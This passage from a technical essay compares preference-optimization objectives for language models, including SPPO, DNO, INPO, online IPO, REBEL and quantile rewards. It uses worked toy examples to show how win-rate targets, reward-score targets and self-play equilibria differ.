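Wu and colleagues derive the constant 1/(2β) by assuming that a fair coin flip decides every pairwise preference. As the number of responses grows, all win rates then approach 1/2 and log Z_t approaches 1/(2β). The constant is exact in that case because there are no preferences to learn. They also show that when the responses have a strict order, log Z_t is log[β·(e^(1/β) − 1)]. This is 0.54 at 1/β = 1, close to the constant's 0.5, but at 1/β = 1000 it is 993, while the constant is 500. They suggest tuning the constant as a hyperparameter and concede that it reduces variance only when it is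 close to the true value.

With limited data, the contradiction may not appear in the loss. Training uses two responses per prompt, and a large network can sometimes meet both targets by taking probability from responses outside the dataset.

### Targets of hundreds of nats

The experiments used 1/β = 1000, so a win rate of 0.8 gives a target of 300 nats, which means multiplying the response's probability by about 10^130. If a 300-token response has an average log-probability of −1 nat per token, its total log-probability is −300, and meeting the target would raise its probability to 1. A shorter response with the same average could not meet the target, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

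Training can't get near such a minimizer. In each round, Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and carried forward the model from the first pass. They list a schedule of 18 passes with a warm-up ratio of 0.1. If the warm-up covers a tenth of the full schedule, as is usual, the learning rate was still rising when the first pass ended.

While the log-ratio is small compared with its target, the gradient of the loss is approximately

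−(2/β)·(ŵ(y) − 1/2)·∇log π(y).

At this setting, SPPO therefore behaves like a policy gradient, raising the winner's log-probability and lowering the loser's in proportion to how far each response's estimated win rate is from a tie. β mostly sets the size of the gradient, and the learning rate and number of steps limit how far the policy moves. A target this far away provides little regularization, although Wu and colleagues attribute SPPO's shorter responses than IPO's to the stronger regularization of its update rule.

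The error in the normalizer also matters less when training stops early. At the start of a round, the average of ∇log π(y) under the sampling policy is zero, so a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The baseline argument for using 1/2 is therefore correct at that point if the training responses are ordinary samples from π_t, but it weakens as the policy moves away from π_t.

The convergence theorem gives no assurance at this setting. Its proof shows that the average policy beats any rival π with probability at least

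(β/2)·(1 − e^(−1/β)) − β·KL(π ‖ π₁)/T.

At 1/β = 1000, the first term is 0.0005, so the guaranteed win rate is at most 0.05%. This bound is too weak to explain SPPO's benchmark results.

### Fitting the difference between two win rates

Fitting the gap between two responses, with T = w_t(y) − w_t(y′), cancels the normalizer. In the toy case, fitting all three gaps gives the tilted distribution exactly. According to Wu and colleagues, REBEL becomes this method when its reward is a win rate. The drawback is that the loss no longer controls each response's own probability, an objection they raise against IPO.

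Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues, uses the same target with a different loss. It fits σ(β·h) to σ(w_t(y) − w_t(y′)) by cross-entropy, and at the exact minimizer β·h again equals the win-rate difference. Since that difference lies between −1 and 1, the target probability lies between 0.269 and 0.731. For A against C, the target is 0.634.

A single policy can match the win-rate differences on every pair, just as it can match reward differences, no matter which policies generated the responses. DNO can therefore include responses from a stronger model in its training pairs. If the targets were binary labels, including those responses could bias the fit.

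The practical version of DNO does not use this target. It samples several responses, adds one from GPT-4, and has GPT-4 rate them all. It then keeps pairs with a large difference in rating and trains on them with the DPO loss, which treats the better response as certain to win. Rosset and colleagues justify this as an approximation for large margins, but the DPO loss replaces a bounded target with one that no finite log-ratio gap can reach. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) call the practical method an iterative form of DPO and note that it doesn't inherit the guarantees of the exact update.

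Tsai and colleagues reimplemented the practical method on two open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, three rounds raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers and corrects for their length. Varying the minimum rating difference between 1 and 5 changed the result by at most 2.4 points. Removing the teacher's responses, removing pairs from earlier rounds, or keeping only pairs that the teacher won each lowered the result by 6 to 10 points. These are single runs, with GPT-4o as both teacher and judge. They suggest that the choice of training pairs matters a good deal, but they are not evidence for the win-rate target, because the practical method doesn't use it.

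### Self-play without estimating a win rate

Self-play can also use binary labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, apply IPO's averaging argument in every round. Both responses are drawn independently from π_t, so their method, INPO, can fit the labels directly without estimating a win rate. They argue that this avoids both the extra comparisons needed for the estimate and the errors in it.

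INPO also keeps a permanent pull towards the original model. SPPO resets its reference every round, so nothing in its objective limits the total distance from the starting point. In INPO, the reference for each round is a geometric mixture of the current and original policies:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−α)·π_ref(y)^α·exp(w_t(y)/β), with α between 0 and 1.

If a policy reproduces itself under this update, the powers of π can be collected on one side, which gives

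π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/(αβ)),

where w is the win rate against π itself. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which both players pay a KL penalty of strength αβ for leaving π_ref. The permanent pull also makes the last policy converge, at a rate of 1/T, so there is no need to average over rounds. Zhang and colleagues assume bounded log-ratios for this result. Their bound on the remaining KL divergence after three rounds is at least 8/(αβ)² nats, which is too loose to say much about a real run. In their experiments, removing the pull towards π_ref lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 42.6% to 41.6%.

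The binary target saves fewer comparisons in practice than in theory. INPO generates eight responses and finds the best and worst with a knockout tournament of 11 comparisons, whereas comparing all pairs would take 28. SPPO uses five responses, which need only 10 comparisons. The tournament also violates the binary target's assumption that the two responses are independent draws from π_t, because it selects the best and worst of eight.

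Online IPO, from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, keeps π_ref fixed and draws both responses from the policy as it trains. Its fixed point satisfies π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/β), which is again a regularized Nash equilibrium, and its expected gradient points in the same direction as self-play in that game. In the experiments, however, a preference model estimates the probability p that the first response wins, and the loss counts both orders of the pair, weighted by p and 1 − p:

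p·(β·h − 1/2)² + (1 − p)·(β·h + 1/2)² = (β·h − (p − 1/2))² + a constant.

As implemented, online IPO fits an estimated win rate for each pair. This is sensible because the preference model already produces a probability when it compares two responses, and using that probability avoids the noise of sampling a binary label from it. Always recording the response with an estimated win rate above 1/2 as the winner would change the average target, and therefore the equilibrium. Human judgments don't come with a probability, so the argument for binary labels is much stronger for human data.

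The same paper provides some evidence against the idea that fitting each response separately is better. It compares online IPO with Nash-MD-PG, an earlier self-play method that updates one response at a time in proportion to its preference probability minus 1/2, with a correction for distance from π_ref. Nash-MD-PG draws the opponent's response from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. The implementation approximates this by mixing the two models' logits one token at a time, because sampling whole responses from the exact mixture is infeasible. On summarization with a 770-million-parameter model, an AI judge preferred online IPO's summaries to Nash-MD-PG's 62% of the time. The paper argues that updating both responses together can reduce the variance of the gradient. The result comes from a single task with fresh samples at every step, so it may not carry over to SPPO,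 which trains on a fixed batch in each round.

When all the data come from the current policy, a good response that the policy rarely produces may never enter a comparison, whether the targets are binary or estimated. A better estimate of the win rate wouldn't solve this problem, since it only improves the targets for responses that the policy has already sampled. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that standard iterative self-play can become exponentially less efficient as the inverse of the KL coefficient grows. Their method adds an explicit incentive to explore and a term that resembles supervised fine-tuning.

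### Correcting overconfident win rates

An estimated win rate is useful only if the preference model's probabilities are accurate. *S-SPPO* reports that PairRM often gives extreme probabilities to pairs of responses that mean almost the same thing, including pairs with a semantic similarity above 0.9. SPPO then trains the policy to favor one of two answers that a reader would consider equivalent.

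S-SPPO moves the target towards a tie when the responses are similar:

ŵ_c(y) = 1/2 + (1 − S)·(ŵ(y) − 1/2).

S is the cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings from a separate model, with negative values set to zero. The general formula averages the similarity over all the other samples, but the implementation uses only the similarity between the selected winner and loser. An estimated win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54 when S is 0.9, and stays at 0.9 when S is zero. Within a pair, this adjustment is equivalent to dividing β by 1 − S, so the policy stays closer to its previous version on similar responses.

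The similarity of two responses is an imperfect guide to how much a preference between them should count. Two solutions to a maths problem can differ by a single digit and have nearly identical embeddings even though only one is correct. A confident preference for the correct solution is then justified, and adjusting for similarity removes most of this useful signal.

*S-SPPO* proves that the adjusted preferences still define a constant-sum game, because similarity is the same in both directions and the two adjusted probabilities of a pair still sum to 1. The convergence theorem therefore still applies, but it now guarantees convergence to the equilibrium of the adjusted game. In the three-way cycle, suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.8 and C resembles neither. The adjustment reduces A's margin over B from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the other two margins at 0.5. The equilibrium moves from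 one third each to 0.455 each for A and B and 0.091 for C. The new equilibrium may be closer to what raters want if PairRM was wrong about A and B, but if PairRM was right, the adjustment has introduced an error that further rounds won't remove.

S-SPPO also adds a loss term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two responses. According to the paper, targets close to a tie may do little to keep these representations distinct. If the term has weight λ and its size is at most M, the equilibrium of the full game is also an approximate equilibrium of the adjusted game, in which a player could gain at most 2λM by switching policies.

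## The case for reward scores

The win rate of a response changes whenever the opposing policy changes, so SPPO has to estimate it again in every round. A reward score depends only on the prompt and the response. A trained reward model can score any two responses to a prompt, and the difference between their scores is a regression target for that pair, no matter which policies wrote them.

### What a reward model adds to the labels

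Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, but under Bradley–Terry nine score differences determine all 45 win probabilities. In the toy case, where A, B and C have rewards 4, 1 and 0, enough comparisons of A with B and of B with C give differences of 3 and 1, which sum to 4. The model can then predict that A beats C with probability σ(4) = 0.982, even if no rater has compared them. A reward model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a judgment of one summary affects the scores of similar summaries of other texts.

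A policy trained on binary labels can pool information in the same way, as in the linear example for IPO. Fisch and colleagues argue for a separate reward model mostly because it gives developers control. They can regularize the reward model, combine several of them, and check their predictions before policy training begins. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, because nobody needs it once training ends. Its scores are finite, so three raters who happen to agree don't produce an infinite target.

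The regression needs reward scores but no preference labels, so developers can generate as many new response pairs as they like and score them with the reward model. For a fixed dataset, they can calculate every score in parallel, once, before training the policy. But the new scores add no human judgements. Training on more scored pairs brings the policy closer to the distribution tilted by the reward model's scores, including the model's errors. Those errors can be substantial. The reward models trained in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) picked the preferred response in only 67.8% of dialogue pairs and 73.3% of summary pairs, although disagreement between raters probably explains part of the shortfall.

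The case for reward scores is strongest when a reward model already supplies the labels. Online versions of DPO and IPO often use a reward model to label the winning response and then discard the scores. Suppose three responses score 4, 3.9 and 0, and the higher-scoring response always wins. If all pairs are equally common, IPO puts the middle response halfway between the other two, even though its score is almost as high as the best. Mao and colleagues use a similar example to argue for fitting score differences directly.

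### REBEL's update

REBEL, from Gao and colleagues, trains in rounds. In round t it draws y from the current policy π_t and y′ from a base distribution μ, which can be π_t itself or a fixed dataset. It scores both responses and minimizes the average of

(β·(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_t(y′)]) − (r(y) − r(y′)))².

REBEL's loss comes from each round's objective, which is to maximize E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_t). As with a fixed reference policy, taking the difference between two responses' rewards cancels the normalizing constant exactly, so REBEL doesn't need the value that SPPO substitutes for it.

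If the fit is exact for every pair, r(y) − β·log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] must be the same for all responses. Rearranging gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Maximizing expected reward minus a KL divergence penalty is a step of mirror descent, an optimization method in which each step maximizes a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. Here the approximation is exact because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities.

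After T rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(T·r(y)/β), so T rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/T. In the toy case at β = 1, the probability of A is 0.936 after one round and 0.997 after two. The policy after T rounds maximizes E[r(y)] − (β/T)·KL(π ‖ π₀). A policy that always gives the best response y* would score r(y*) − (β/T)·log[1/π₀(y*)] on this objective. The expected reward after T rounds therefore falls short of r(y*) by at most (β/T)·log[1/π₀(y*)], a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

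REBEL's objective therefore doesn't limit the total distance from the original model either. Gao and colleagues prefer this to a fixed reference because a policy tied to π₀ can move around it without improving steadily when the fits are only approximate. Developers who want a permanent pull towards π_ref can subtract λ·log[π_t(y)/π_ref(y)] from the score in each round. The update then has the same geometric mixture as INPO, with α = λ/β, and its fixed point is the tilted distribution π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)/Z.

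### The link to natural policy gradient

A real network can't make an exact mirror-descent step, but a linear approximation shows what a small step does. Write g(y) for the gradient of log π(y) at the current parameters and δ for the change in the parameters. For small δ the log-ratio is about g(y)·δ, which turns REBEL's loss into a linear regression:

E[(β·(g(y) − g(y′))·δ − (r(y) − r(y′)))²].

Suppose both responses are independent draws from π_t. Since g averages zero under π_t, the cross terms vanish, and the smallest δ that minimizes the loss is

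δ = (1/β)·F⁺·E[g(y)·r(y)], where F = E[g(y)g(y)ᵀ].

The expectation E[g(y)·r(y)] is the ordinary policy gradient. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the policy's output distribution changes as the parameters move, and F⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. Multiplying the policy gradient by F⁺ gives the natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning method that limits the change in the output distribution instead of in the parameters. Gao and colleagues describe this method as REBEL with one Gauss–Newton step per round, which means linearizing the regression once and solving it. When y′ comes from a different distribution μ, their result averages over an equal mixture of π_t and μ and subtracts the mean reward under π_t from each score.

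Calculating F⁺ is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, so REBEL minimizes its loss with AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimizer. At the start of a round, the gradient of the loss is −4β·E[g(y)·r(y)], which is proportional to the ordinary policy gradient. The update approaches the natural gradient only as the optimizer gets close to solving the round's regression. REBEL is still simpler than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO keeps the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network in memory, and clips large updates. REBEL needs neither clipping nor the value network, because the score of the second response acts as a baseline for the first.

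Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for inexact fits. Suppose the mean squared error on pairs from the sampling distribution is at most ε in every round. With a suitable β, at least one of the T policies then has an expected reward within a constant multiple of

√(1/T) + √(C·ε)

of any comparison policy π*, where C is the largest value of π*(y)/μ(y). If π* gives a response probability 0.5 and μ gives it one in a million, C is at least 500,000, and ε has to be below 0.000002 to keep C·ε under 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only for policies that stay close to what μ already produces.

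Sampling several responses from π_t and training on the best and the worst improves coverage and widens the score gap. Unlike a binary label, an accurate score difference is still a valid target after this selection.

### Recovering the exact tilt, and the remark about IPO

Fisch and colleagues keep the reference policy fixed and call the regression "reward model distillation". They prove that it exactly recovers the tilted distribution if every reward is finite and every pair can appear in the data.

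The proof starts from the tilted distribution, which meets every target and so has zero loss. Any other minimizer must also have zero loss on every pair, which gives it the same log-ratio gaps. Since probabilities sum to 1, the two policies are identical. The frequency of each pair doesn't matter as long as it is positive. The coverage condition is stronger than necessary because gaps add up along a chain of pairs, so comparing A with B and B with C also fixes the gap between A and C.

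Real datasets cover far less than this, so both responses in a pair can still lose probability to unscored texts, as they can in IPO.

Fisch and colleagues say that their theorem strictly generalizes IPO, with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. But the theorem requires each response to have one fixed reward, and these rewards depend on the opponent and on chance. In the toy case, B gets 1 when it beats C and 0 when it loses to A, and its reward against C can differ between raters. No policy can meet all the resulting targets, so the minimum loss is above zero and the proof no longer works.

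Azar and colleagues instead use an averaging argument to derive what IPO learns. The theorem does apply if the reward is the win rate w(y) against μ, which is fixed and finite. But unlike a score from a reward model, that reward depends on the sampling policy.

### Scores have no fixed scale

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result, but multiplying the scores does. Doubling them is equivalent to halving β, which in the toy case raises the probability of A from 0.936 to 0.997. Win rates don't have this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1.

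Bradley–Terry fixes the scale by making a score difference equal to the log-odds of winning, but regularization can shrink a reward model's scores, and a model trained to predict ratings may use different units. Verdicts also provide little information about large differences. Score differences of 5 and 8 correspond to win probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.9997, which would take hundreds of comparisons to tell apart. At β = 1, however, raising the difference from 5 to 8 multiplies the odds between the two responses in the tilted distribution by e³, or about 20.

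Rho argues against giving easy pairs the largest gaps. MADPO strengthens the training signal for pairs with a small difference in reward model scores and weakens it for pairs with a large one, to learn from subtle preferences without becoming overconfident about obvious ones. A score target does the reverse, because it requires the largest policy changes for the pairs with the largest score differences.

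At NVIDIA, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, give the reward scale its own coefficient η and fit β·h to η·(r(y) − r(y′)). (Here η multiplies the reward, whereas in REBEL it is 1/β.) With a squared loss, only the ratio η/β affects the minimizer, because

(β·h − η·(r(y) − r(y′)))² = β²·(h − (η/β)·(r(y) − r(y′)))².

The second coefficient changes only the size of the loss. The other option, replacing the squared error with the KL divergence from the target probability σ(η·(r(y) − r(y′))) to the policy's probability σ(β·h), also changes how the loss treats errors, although an exact fit gives the same policy under both losses. If η·(r(y) − r(y′)) is 8 and β·h is 4, the derivative of half the squared error with respect to β·h has size 4, while that of the KL loss has size σ(8) − σ(4) = 0.018. The KL loss therefore barely distinguishes between large and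 very large reward differences, but it limits the damage from an absurdly high score.

The framework includes IPO as a squared loss with target 1/2, and DPO as the KL loss with an infinite target. It also extends to K responses per prompt. For each response, the squared version takes the error β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − η·r(y), subtracts the average error of the other responses, and squares the result. Expanding the squares gives the pairwise loss summed over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, up to a constant factor. Sun and colleagues show that when the responses are fresh samples from the policy and η = 1, the method is equivalent to REINFORCE leave-one-out, a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline.

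### Fitting the closest of several reward models

A single reward model may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic objective for a set of plausible reward models. For each model, they calculate how much the policy's expected reward exceeds that of π_ref. They then maximize the smallest of these differences minus β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). A set that is too small may not contain a good model, but if the set is too large, almost any change to the policy will lower expected reward under at least one model, so the policy will stay close to π_ref.

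In their second theorem, the solution is the policy with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π) among those obtained by tilting π_ref by each reward model. The theorem can fail for a finite set of models. In the toy case at β = 1, suppose one model gives rewards of 4, 1 and 0 and another gives −4, −1 and 0. The solution under the theorem is then the policy tilted by the second model, but that policy's objective value is −1.80, lower than the reference policy's value of 0.

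The proof exchanges a maximum and a minimum, which requires the set to contain every weighted average of its members. Including these averages corrects the result, and the best policy is then the tilt by whichever average gives the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π). In the example, equal weights cancel all the rewards, so the solution is π_ref.

The training loss is a practical approximation:

min over i of E[(β·h − (r_i(y) − r_i(y′)))²] + γ·KL(π_ref ‖ π).

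Fisch and colleagues choose the closest reward model separately for each mini-batch. At the start of training h is zero, so the closest model is the one with the smallest squared score differences on that batch. A model with small-scale scores would therefore have an advantage regardless of its accuracy, so the members of an ensemble need comparable scales. In the experiments, a separate "oracle" reward model supplied the preference labels. The five ensemble members started from the same base model, but their training data differed in how often the longer response won, from 20% to 80% of pairs.

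The KL term is useful even with a single reward model because it penalizes the policy for making responses from π_ref less probable. The pairwise loss cannot do this when both responses in a pair lose probability together. Fisch and colleagues show that this single-model version is implicitly pessimistic about all rewards whose differences between responses are close enough to those of the chosen model.

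### A separate scale for each prompt

One value of β can correct a scale that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but not scores that vary widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Value-based calibration, the method of Mao and colleagues, divides each score difference by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. They estimate the standard deviation from samples of the reference model, using eight responses per prompt for dialogue and sixteen for summarization. The solution becomes

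π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/(β·s)),

where s is the standard deviation. In effect, each prompt has its own coefficient β·s, and the KL penalty is stronger where the scores vary more.

In the toy case, the standard deviation under the uniform reference is 1.70, so at β = 1 the tilted distribution is 0.790, 0.135 and 0.075. Dividing all three rewards by 100 before normalizing gives the same distribution. This is useful if only the units have changed, but it discards information if the responses really are almost equally good. When eight samples express the same correct answer in slightly different words, errors in the reward model may cause most of the variation in their scores. Normalization then makes these errors as large as the real quality differences on other prompts.

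The targets are also very large. Mao and colleagues use β = 0.05, so a score difference of one standard deviation requires a log-ratio gap of 20 nats, which multiplies the odds between the responses by nearly 500 million. As with SPPO, the learning rate and training length probably limit the policy's movement more than the target does.

Mao and colleagues combine the squared errors of all pairs for a prompt with the function λ·log Σ exp(error/λ), where λ = 0.2, instead of averaging them. A pair with a squared error of 1 gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a pair with no error. They intend this to speed up learning from difficult pairs. If the policy can meet all the targets, the minimizer stays the same. Otherwise, the worst-fitted pairs dominate the loss, and the result that only average targets matter no longer applies.

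### Replacing a score with its quantile

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) removes the dependence on scale by replacing each score with its quantile among responses from the reference policy. The quantile q(y) is the probability that a random reference response scores no higher than y. It stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. If the higher-scoring response always wins and ties are rare, q(y) is also the win rate of y against the reference policy.

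The quantile has a known normalizing constant as well. Without ties, the quantiles of responses drawn from π_ref are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. Averaging exp(q/β) over this range gives

Z = β·(e^(1/β) − 1).

Wu and colleagues derived the same value for strictly ordered responses. Since Z is known, least squares can fit β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to q(y) − β·log Z for each response on its own, without SPPO's approximate constant.

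β then has the same meaning for every prompt and every reward model. For small β, the most that training can multiply a response's probability by is about 1/β, and the KL divergence from π_ref is about log(1/β) − 1. At β = 0.01 these values are 100 and 3.6 nats. With raw scores, the same β could produce almost any KL divergence.

But quantiles ignore the distance between scores. If three equally likely responses score 4, 3.9 and 0, their quantiles are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so the middle response is again halfway between the others. Estimating the quantiles also requires reference samples for every prompt. Eight samples allow only nine possible estimates, and every response that scores higher than all eight gets the same value.

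Ties need separate treatment. Suppose a maths answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and 1% of reference answers are correct. Correct answers have a quantile of 1 and wrong ones 0.99, a difference of only 0.01. Counting ties as half a win changes the quantiles to 0.995 and 0.495, a difference of 0.5. But they are still not spread evenly, so the formula for Z does not hold.

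## Whether the three targets aim at the same distribution

The three targets lead to different distributions even with unlimited, correct data. Regression on reward scores tilts the reference policy by r(y), and IPO tilts it by w(y), the win rate against the sampling policy μ. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim of self-play as the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival policy is as high as possible. A developer who wants the reward tilt but trains with IPO will therefore get a different distribution from the one they wanted, even if every label is correct.

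### The same preferences under each aim

In the toy case, A, B and C have rewards 4, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, and the reference policy is uniform. The reward gap is 3 between A and B and 1 between B and C. Against a uniform μ, the win rates are 0.812, 0.426 and 0.262, so the corresponding gaps are 0.385 and 0.164, a ratio of 2.35 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

At β = 1 the win-rate tilt is 0.443, 0.301 and 0.256 for A, B and C, far flatter than the reward tilt of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Most of that difference arises because win rates and rewards are in different units. Lowering β to 0.137 for the win rates gives A and C the same log-ratio gap as the rewards do at β = 1, and the two tilts then differ only in where B falls between A and C.

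| Aim | β | Log-ratio gap, A to B | Log-ratio gap, B to C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt by reward | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 |
| Tilt by win rate against uniform μ | 0.137 | 2.81 | 1.19 | 0.927, 0.056, 0.017 |
| Self-play with a permanent pull towards π_ref | 0.137 | 3.26 | 0.31 | 0.937, 0.036, 0.027 |
| Self-play without that pull | any | no limit | no limit | 1, 0, 0 |

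After rescaling, the win-rate tilt is close to the reward tilt. It gives B about a fifth more probability than the reward tilt does, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is only 0.001 nats. Self-play with a permanent pull nearly erases the difference between B and C, because the opponent is then almost always A, and both lose to A nearly every time.

Hu and colleagues propose another aim, a policy whose probabilities reproduce the raters' proportions, so that π(y)/(π(y) + π(y′)) equals P(y beats y′). In the toy case, this policy is the same as the reward tilt at β = 1 because the reference policy is uniform. Smaller values of β favor the preferred responses more strongly than the raters do. In one of their simulations, the ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but with a coefficient of 0.00001, DPO and IPO both put all the probability on the first response. This is correct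 under the regularized objective, but Hu and colleagues count it as a failure.

### Why win rates flatten large differences

Under Bradley–Terry, the centred win rate for a single pair is σ(Δ) − 1/2, where Δ is the reward difference. The logistic function has slope 1/4 at zero, so the centred win rate is about Δ/4 for small Δ. It never exceeds 1/2, however large Δ becomes.

If the rewards in the toy case were 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the ratio of the two win-rate gaps would be 3.00 to 1, the same as the ratio of the reward gaps. IPO at β/4 would then give almost exactly the reward tilt at β. If the rewards were 40, 10 and 0, every verdict would be practically certain. The win rates would be 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and the ratio of their gaps would fall to 1 to 1.

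The flattening also depends on the opponents. The gap between two responses is

w(y) − w(y′) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − σ(r(y′) − r(z))], with z drawn from μ.

The logistic function is steep only near zero, so y and y′ have clearly different win rates against an opponent only if its reward is near theirs or between them. Against opponents much stronger or much weaker than both, their win rates are almost the same.

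| μ for A, B, C | Win rates of A, B, C | Gap A to B divided by gap B to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.931, 0.640, 0.429 | 1.4 |
| 1/3 each | 0.812, 0.426, 0.262 | 2.35 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.593, 0.161, 0.091 | 6.2 |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row of this table; only μ differs. IPO therefore aims at a different distribution for each μ, even where Bradley–Terry holds and the order of the responses does not change. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) defines IPO's reward as the win rate against π_ref and notes that this choice is usual but not necessary. A developer who buys a preference dataset may not know what μ was.

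### A cycle of preferences

Suppose now that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences under Bradley–Terry, because a probability of 0.8 requires a reward difference of log 4, or about 1.386. A's reward would therefore have to be about 4.16 lower than itself after one trip around the cycle, which is impossible.

Cycles can arise even when every rater has a consistent ranking, but the three probabilities then can't average more than 2/3, because a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle. If each probability is 0.8, some raters must have cyclic preferences themselves. Under a uniform μ, every response has a win rate of 1/2, so IPO returns the reference policy at every β, as it does when each win is certain.

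The tie depends on μ being uniform. In this cycle,

w(A) = 1/2 + 0.3·(μ(B) − μ(C)),

and the other two win rates follow the same pattern. Suppose the sampling policy writes answer B in three different wordings, answers A and C in one wording each, and all five texts are equally common. Then μ is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the win rates are 0.62, 0.50 and 0.38. With a reference policy that is uniform over the three answers, IPO at β = 0.1 gives 0.718, 0.216 and 0.065. A leads because the sampling policy often produces the answer that A beats. If C had the three wordings, B would lead.

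A reward model has the same weakness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof that Bradley–Terry rewards, fitted to unlimited comparisons with a free score for each response, rank responses exactly by their win rate against the sampling distribution. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) include versions of the same result. The proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives

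w(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))], with z drawn from μ.

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher win rate means a higher reward. Solving the equation for the cycle with three wordings of B gives rewards of about 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. The fitted model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.73, but C actually beats A with probability 0.8. Reward scores depend on μ unless Bradley–Terry holds or the scores measure something other than raters' comparisons.

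One remedy in the same survey weights each response by how much of the response space lies nearest to it, so that paraphrases share a weight. The result then depends on how the developer measures similarity instead of on μ.

### What self-play returns on the cycle

The equilibrium of this game gives one third to each response. Exact copies don't change this, since the three wordings of B would share B's third. According to the survey, near-copies can change it, even if they are arbitrarily close. Munos and colleagues add that the equilibrium needs only a preference model, which in the ideal case learns P(y beats y′) for each pair regardless of how often the pair occurs. With limited data or an imperfect model, the sampling policy matters again, because it determines which pairs the model predicts well.

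A policy that starts at one third each never moves under the update, because all win rates are equal. Starting from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with β = 0.1, self-play without a permanent pull gives B a probability of 0.907 after four rounds and A a probability of 0.864 after six. As in the cycle of certain wins, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy never falls. It can't level off either, because it could do so only at a policy with equal win rates, and only the equilibrium has those. The latest policy therefore keeps circling, even if the average over rounds converges.

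A permanent pull towards π_ref lets the latest policy converge, as in INPO, but it also changes the distribution the policy converges to. Munos and colleagues prove that the regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium is again one third each if the reference is uniform, but otherwise it depends on the strength of the pull.

Munos and colleagues consider an equilibrium fairer than maximizing a fitted reward when raters disagree. In their example, each of three types of rater has one strict preference and is otherwise indifferent, and the three preferences form a cycle. Maximizing a fitted reward always produces the first response if the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and always produces the second if it makes up slightly more. The equilibrium gives each of the three responses a probability close to one third in both cases.

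The comparison leaves out the KL penalty, however. If the first type's share is 0.01 below one third, the win rates of the first two responses differ by 0.005 under a uniform μ. At β = 0.1, IPO raises the first response's probability relative to the second's by only 5%. With just two responses, an unregularized equilibrium also jumps from always choosing the second when 49% of raters prefer the first to always choosing the first when 51% do.

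### Should near-certain preferences count for more?

Azar and colleagues want a bounded quantity so that near-certain preferences can't override the reference policy. Suppose there are two responses and a uniform reference, and the estimated probability that the first wins rises from 0.999 to 0.9999. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so the reward tilt at β = 1 multiplies the policy's odds of choosing the first response over the second by ten. The win-rate tilt at β = 0.137 raises those odds by 0.7%. Few datasets contain enough comparisons to distinguish the two probabilities, so the tenfold change would mostly reflect sampling error.

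The objection to bounded win rates is that they discard how much better one response is than another. A policy that answers A 28% of the time and C otherwise has a higher expected reward than one that always answers B, 1.12 against 1. But it beats the second policy only 46% of the time, and its win rate against a uniform μ is also lower, 0.416 against 0.426. Expected reward and win rate therefore rank the two policies differently, even though Bradley–Terry describes every preference perfectly. Munos and colleagues make this point about reward maximization in general. Without constraints, always answering A would be best by both criteria. The difference matters because the KL penalty and the limits of a real network force a choice between imperfect policies.

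Whether the second policy is better depends on what the rewards measure. If a reward of 4 means A helps users four times as much as B does, relative to C, expected reward is the sensible criterion. Bradley–Terry scores don't necessarily have this meaning, because they measure how reliably raters agree, and raters can agree almost unanimously about a trivial improvement such as a corrected typo.

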